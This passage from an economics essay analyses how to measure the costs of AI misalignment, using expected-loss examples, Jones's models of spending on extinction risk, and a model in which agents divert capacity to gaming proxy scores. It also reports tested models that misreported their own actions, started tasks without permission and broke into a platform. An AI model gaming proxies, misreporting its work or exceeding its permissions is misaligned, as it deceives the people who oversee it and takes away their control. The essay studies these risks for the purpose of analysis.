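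In a smaller follow-up without the platform, Zhang and colleagues varied the information they gave the models. The models identified the best option in all 89 valid answers when they were shown the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they had just the formula, with Claude giving 18 of those 26. They identified it in 3 of 89 when they had only the income, fatigue and other figures, with no rule for weighing them. Models don't see such scores for real users, so in practice a bad choice could come from a conflicting objective, a misunderstanding of what the user wants or an arithmetic error.

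The researchers defined what counts as a loss, so the experiment can measure it exactly. It can't show how many real workers share the preferences used in the experiment, follow an agent's advice or override it. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving randomly selected workers access to an agent, then recording its recommendations, the workers' final choices and the hours they say they want.

Income records alone would not be enough. Suppose two workers each earn $800 a week, but one's agent has pushed her into working more than she wants and the other's has left her with too little work. Their tax records look the same. If a tax change led both agents to cut hours slightly, the first worker would move closer to the hours she wants and the second would move further from them. Zhang and colleagues call income "welfare-opaque" when the same observable responses could have different effects on welfare.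 They prove that this can happen across a whole economy, even if the government knows the income distribution and how income responds to taxes.

Economists are also studying AI agents and advisers in consumer decisions, bargaining and property-tax appeals. A change in what people buy or agree to is easier to observe than a loss. To measure the loss from a shopping agent's choice, a researcher would need to know which products were available and how much the user valued each one, because a more expensive purchase could be a better one. In bargaining, prices are easy to record, but if a buyer's agent overpays by $10, the seller gains $10, so the two together may have lost nothing.

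Luck can also hide the loss from bad financial advice. Suppose an agent steers someone with $10,000 into a fund that charges 1% a year when an otherwise identical one charges 0.2%. She can expect to lose about $80 a year. If the markets move the fund up or down by 15%, her savings change by $1,500, so she could learn very little about the quality of the advice from her account balance. A researcher who knew both funds' fees could calculate the expected loss immediately.

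### Why there is no total

These results cannot be added together directly because they are measured in chronic conditions, standard deviations and points on an invented scale. Converting them into money would require putting a price on both a missed place in a care programme and an unwanted political tweet. The results also cover very few of the systems in use. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) quotes one organisation that pays for health care, which reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care programmes to marketing.

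Delayed harms are especially easy to miss. If engagement ranking rewards angry tweets, people may learn to write more of them, and those tweets will also appear in the chronological feed. Suppose the average anger in a feed would be 1.0 if nobody had ever used engagement ranking, but is now 1.5 in the chronological feed and 1.97 in the engagement feed. Comparing today's feeds would give a difference of 0.47, less than half the true effect of 0.97. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but also note that the short-term effects might fade. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups, but they would also miss any change in what people across the whole platform choose to post.

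Public databases of AI incidents can help people discover kinds of failure that nobody had considered, but the number of incidents is a poor measure of loss. A single misjudged loan and a nationwide error in health software could each be one entry. If a system causes each of a million users to lose 0.05 points, the total loss is 50,000 points, but there may be no event for anyone to report. A patient whom health software never selects for extra care is also unlikely to know that software with a different objective would have selected her.

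The number of reports also depends on how many people use AI and how closely journalists and researchers are watching. If reports double while the number of users triples, the rate per user falls by a third. Even a complete list of harmful events would leave out the benefits of the same systems and mix harms from wrong objectives with those from software bugs, deliberate misuse and ordinary mistakes. To measure losses from misalignment using such a list, researchers would have to investigate the system's objective in each case, the value of what people lost and what would otherwise have happened.

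## What misalignment costs before any harm occurs

An AI system with a badly wrong objective exposes people to risk even if it has never hurt anyone, and they may have paid to reduce that risk. An incident database would have no entry for such a system, and people who count only realised losses would say it has cost nothing so far.

### A clean record and a bad bet

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent's objective rewards prompt payment but gives no weight to spotting forgeries. Each payment gains the company 1 point with probability 99%, because suppliers offer a discount for prompt payment, and loses it 1,000 points with probability 1%. The expected result of each payment is

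$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -9.01$$

The company should switch the agent off, but its accounts may not show why for some time. The chance that $n$ payments in a row go well is $0.99^n$, or 37% for 100 payments. The company would have to watch 299 payments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, and by then its expected total loss would be about 2,700 points.

Rarer and larger losses are even harder to see:

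| Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Expected result per payment | Payments for a 95% chance of seeing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | −9.01 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | −9.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | −9.0001 | 29,956 |

The expected result barely changes from row to row, but the company needs a hundred times as many payments in the last row as in the first.

A clean record is still some evidence of safety. If the company initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have the 1% flaw or be flawless, 100 good payments reduce the probability of the flaw from 50% to 27%. However, the next payment still has an expected result of −1.68, because the expected loss from a flawed agent is large enough to outweigh the 73% chance that the agent is flawless and gains one point. The next payment would have a positive expected result only after 219 good payments in a row.

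This calculation also assumes that future invoices resemble past ones. If forgers haven't yet noticed that the company uses the agent, the agent's record is very weak evidence of what will happen once they do.

### What a near miss adds

In July 2026, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent produced malicious code that an outside software maintainer rejected. The realised loss in such a case may be only the time someone spends reading the code. The expected loss when the code arrives depends on how likely a maintainer is to accept it and how much damage it would then do. If one maintainer in ten would accept code that does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $100,000.

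Near misses can reveal a danger sooner than accidents do. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1% of its runs, and a human check fails to stop 1% of those attempts. Harm then occurs in one run in 10,000, so researchers would need almost 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They would need only 299 runs for the same chance of seeing an attempt. They could then study separately how often the check fails.

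A single rejection tells them little about that. A check that fails half the time would also have stopped the attempt half the time.

### Putting a price on a catastrophe

Governments already put a price on small chances of death. If a million people would each pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of around $10 million when they assess safety rules.

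*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion.

This is the value of removing the whole risk, but money might remove only part of it. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that spending $x$ reduces the risk to

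$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\phi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $\alpha$ measures how effective the spending is. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over the next ten years and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The table shows how much a country should spend each year during the decade if it cares only about people already alive, except in the last row.

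| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| People also value future generations equal in number to the present population | 29.5% |

In the baseline case, this spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so people would pay a great deal and most of the risk would remain.

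Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33% of the simulations. By his approximation, in the baseline case, the first dollar spent buys safety worth about three dollars. If the initial risk were only 0.1%, it would buy about 30 cents' worth, so it would be better to spend nothing.

These figures put a price on a risk but aren't evidence of its size. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His 1% is cautious by comparison, but the survey only records opinions. He also includes the danger that people might deliberately use AI to design a virus, so only part of the price is for misalignment.

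Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but questions whether people value avoiding extinction as highly as the calculation implies. She uses asteroid defence as a comparison. She roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones would value a life ten years from now.

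People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, they may misjudge very small probabilities, or each country may hope another will pay. Low spending on preventing asteroid impacts is therefore weak evidence about what people would pay if they understood the risk and could make everyone contribute.

### How far the price depends on the utility function

Jones kept people's attitude to risk fixed in his estimates of spending. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, varies it. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, but each year also brings a 1% chance of extinction. Utility from consumption $c$ is

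$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}$$

or $\bar u + \log c$ when $\theta = 1$. A higher $\theta$ means that extra consumption loses its appeal faster. Death has a utility of zero, and Jones chooses the constant $\bar u$ so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption.

Another year of AI use increases consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so they should stop using AI when its value eventually reaches that limit. With log utility, a year of life is worth $6 + \log c$, where $c$ is consumption relative to today's, and reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. With $\theta = 2$, it is worth $7c - 1$ and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

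| $\theta$ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People with log utility should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and people with $\theta = 3$ a chance of only one in fifty. But if the annual risk were 2%, everyone should stop using the AI once a year of life was worth five years' consumption. It is already worth six, so nobody should use the AI at all. Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up", so the table shows how the model behaves and isn't a recommendation.

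Even infinite wealth doesn't change the answer much when $\theta$ is above 1, because utility then has an upper limit. In a second version of the model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. If AI would immediately make consumption infinite, people with $\theta = 2$ should accept a risk of up to 7.1%. With log utility, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

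Longer lives could justify much larger risks, because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, people with $\theta = 2$ should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If it also halved death rates, they should accept up to 29%. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit, because it increases both the loss from extinction and the benefit of longer lives. If AI made consumption infinite, Jones's lower discount rate would reduce the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stayed the same, but raise it from 30% to 91% if AI halved them.

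*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* uses log utility and assumes that people survive the disaster with nothing to consume, so losing all output is infinitely bad. In Jones's model, extinction has a utility of zero, so the loss from it is finite. If both models used log utility, surviving in extreme poverty could count as worse than everyone dying. The estimated loss from a catastrophe therefore depends on how the economist values death as well as on the shape of the utility function.

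### Paying for precautions

People spend money and time on precautions whether or not an accident ever happens. They do this even for a system that turns out to be perfectly aligned, if nobody could tell that in advance, so the spending is partly a result of not knowing what a system will do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, in July, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. The stronger safeguards were meant to prevent further harm, but they followed harm that had already occurred.

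OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer. It also stopped some research that could execute code or reach the internet, and expanded its monitoring of models' tool use.

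The company estimated that monitoring its models adds 20% to the computing used to run them. The report also mentions "significant costs and delays" to research but gives no sum for them. It doesn't estimate how much the measures reduced the risk, so we can't tell whether they were worth the cost.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the model wrote better than its predecessors and could do more long tasks without help. In tests, however, it misreported its own actions more often than the previous version did. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside services when this might be unsafe. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*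 quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it gives to users.

None of these reports puts a value on the use that people gave up. That loss is smaller than the full value of the model, because people could still use earlier models. OpenAI also plans to train new models from the same base, so people may get some of the improvement later.

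If 10 million users would each have gained $3 a month from the better model, and its successor arrives four months later, the delay costs them $120 million. The delay would be worth that if it reduced the probability of a $12 billion loss by more than one percentage point. A survey or a market experiment could estimate what users lose. The change in probability is much harder to estimate, for the same reason that a clean record is weak evidence.

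Not all of these costs come from misalignment. A model that is very good at hacking needs secure premises even if it always obeys, because people could steal or misuse it. The cancelled release is a clearer case of a cost from misalignment, because the model reportedly acted without permission and told users things that were false. Even there, some of the false statements could have been mistakes, made because the model had lost track of its work.

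### When everyone raises the risk together

A company that pays for all its precautions may receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 equally large firms use AI agents, and every agent diverts a tenth of its capacity from useful work to something nobody authorised. The more they divert in total, the more likely they are to cause a disaster that costs each firm $10 million. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* gives the probability of such a common loss as

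$$q = 1 - e^{-\xi X}$$

where $X$ is total diversion and $\xi$ is the sensitivity of the risk to it. If $\xi$ is 0.5 and $X$ is 0.1, the probability is 4.9%. A firm that stopped its own agent from diverting anything would reduce the probability by about 0.005 percentage points. That would be worth $476 to the firm itself, but $476,000 to all the firms together. A precaution costing $10,000 would be well worth taking, yet no firm would choose to pay for it alone.

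In the full model, each investor is so small that it entirely ignores its own effect on the risk. Investors know that a common loss is possible and allow for it when they value their shares, but they take its probability as given when deciding how much AI capacity to buy, so together they can buy too much.

The model also explains how much the agents divert. Each agent divides its firm's capacity $A$ between useful work and an amount $b$ that it uses to raise a proxy score, such as passing a software test without writing the software that the firm wanted. The agent maximises

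$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi \log\!\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the firm's profit, $m$ is the share of profit it expects to keep after allowing for a common loss, and $\psi$ is the weight on the proxy score. The constant $b_0$ affects how quickly further diversion becomes less appealing.

Falling wages restrain the agents to some extent. When all the agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and the agents care about profit as well as the proxy score. But more diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which reduces expected profit and makes the proxy score relatively more attractive.

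Because of these opposing effects, the same agents can behave well or badly, depending on what they expect of each other. Agents who expect the others to divert a lot expect little future profit, so they divert a lot themselves. In one numerical example, with $\psi = 0.023$, diversion can settle at 3% of capacity, where the probability of a common loss is about 14%, or at 87%, where it is nearly 99%. There is a third equilibrium at 35%, but small errors in what agents expect would move the economy away from it.

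An agent with a smaller $\psi$ may divert nothing. In the same example, this is possible whenever $\psi$ is at most 0.020. An agent that diverts nothing can still have a misaligned objective that it doesn't act on, like the system with a slight preference for green tea. However, if $\psi$ is between about 0.017 and 0.020, heavy diversion is also possible. A firm could then test the agent while everyone else's agents were diverting nothing, find nothing wrong, and still face a large loss later.

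When the model includes the decision to invest, firms in the basic version buy too much AI capacity. In one example, at the market level of investment, another unit lowers current welfare by 0.200 but adds only 0.141 in future benefits to society. Welfare is highest with 14% less capacity. Firms ignore that when they all expand, wages rise and the agents divert more, which makes a common loss more likely.

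Sometimes it is better to expand AI capacity in an industry than to cut it. Suppose the economy makes software and consumer devices, and customers want both. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the agents in software firms return to useful work. In 25 of 27 variations of a two-industry example, a small expansion in one industry raised welfare. A small charge on AI capacity in both industries also raised welfare in all 27, because the benefit of less investment in the other industry exceeded any loss from less investment in the first.

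If all firms verify their agents' work more carefully, they produce more and wages rise, which cancels part of the benefit. Under the model's assumptions, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification still raises welfare, because the agents divert less and a shared loss becomes less likely.

Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert in this sense. The researcher asked four AI models for three sets of rough estimates each and put them into the equations. Estimated diversion ranged from 1% to 6.6% of capacity, and the estimated chance of a common loss from 0.1% to 1.3%. Combined with the estimates of how much each disaster would destroy, these figures imply an expected loss of about 0.01% to 0.24% of output. But the AI models also supplied 36 possible scenarios, two of which led to common-loss probabilities of 68% and 83%. All these results depend on AI models' guesses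 about how AI models behave, so they are useful mainly for testing how the equations respond to different inputs.

Countries face a similar problem. If one country pays for research that makes AI safer everywhere, others benefit without contributing. Chevalier adds that if a country instead restricts its own AI development, others might respond by taking more risk, particularly if they have more to gain from faster growth.

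### Whether an expected cost is a separate kind of cost

Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can accept everything so far, because that view already counts expected losses. Monitoring takes extra computing resources that could have been used elsewhere, and a delayed release leaves users without a better tool. None of this requires a new kind of loss, and counting misalignment itself on top of its expected effects would count the same loss twice.

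This is a good objection, but those who raise it still accept that a system can be costly before it harms anyone, so a record without accidents doesn't show that misalignment has had no cost. The objection also implies that researchers can't estimate the cost from outcomes alone when the worst ones are rare. Even if only outcomes matter, they need evidence about near misses, the system's behaviour in unusual situations, or its objective.

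Insurance can turn an expected loss into a realised one. An insurer that knew the odds for the invoice agent would charge at least 10 points per payment, since it would have to pay out 1,000 points in one case out of 100. The company would then see a loss immediately, rather than perhaps hundreds of payments later. Buying insurance at a fair price shouldn't make the company much worse off, which suggests that it had already lost something before it was insured.

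The uninsured company might be lucky and make 100 payments without meeting a forgery. If it then retires the agent, it ends up 100 points richer, although its expected result was a loss of 901. The realised gain is the right figure for its accounts or for a claim for compensation, but the decision to use the agent should be judged by the expected loss.

Expected loss also depends on what people know. An auditor who had checked the 100 invoices beforehand and found no forgeries would have expected a gain of 100 points, while the company, without that information, should have expected a loss of 901. Both would have reasoned correctly. A report of an expected loss should therefore include the evidence behind its probabilities, just as a report of a realised loss should include its baseline.

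People exposed to a risk without their consent may also complain that someone wronged them, which neither figure measures.
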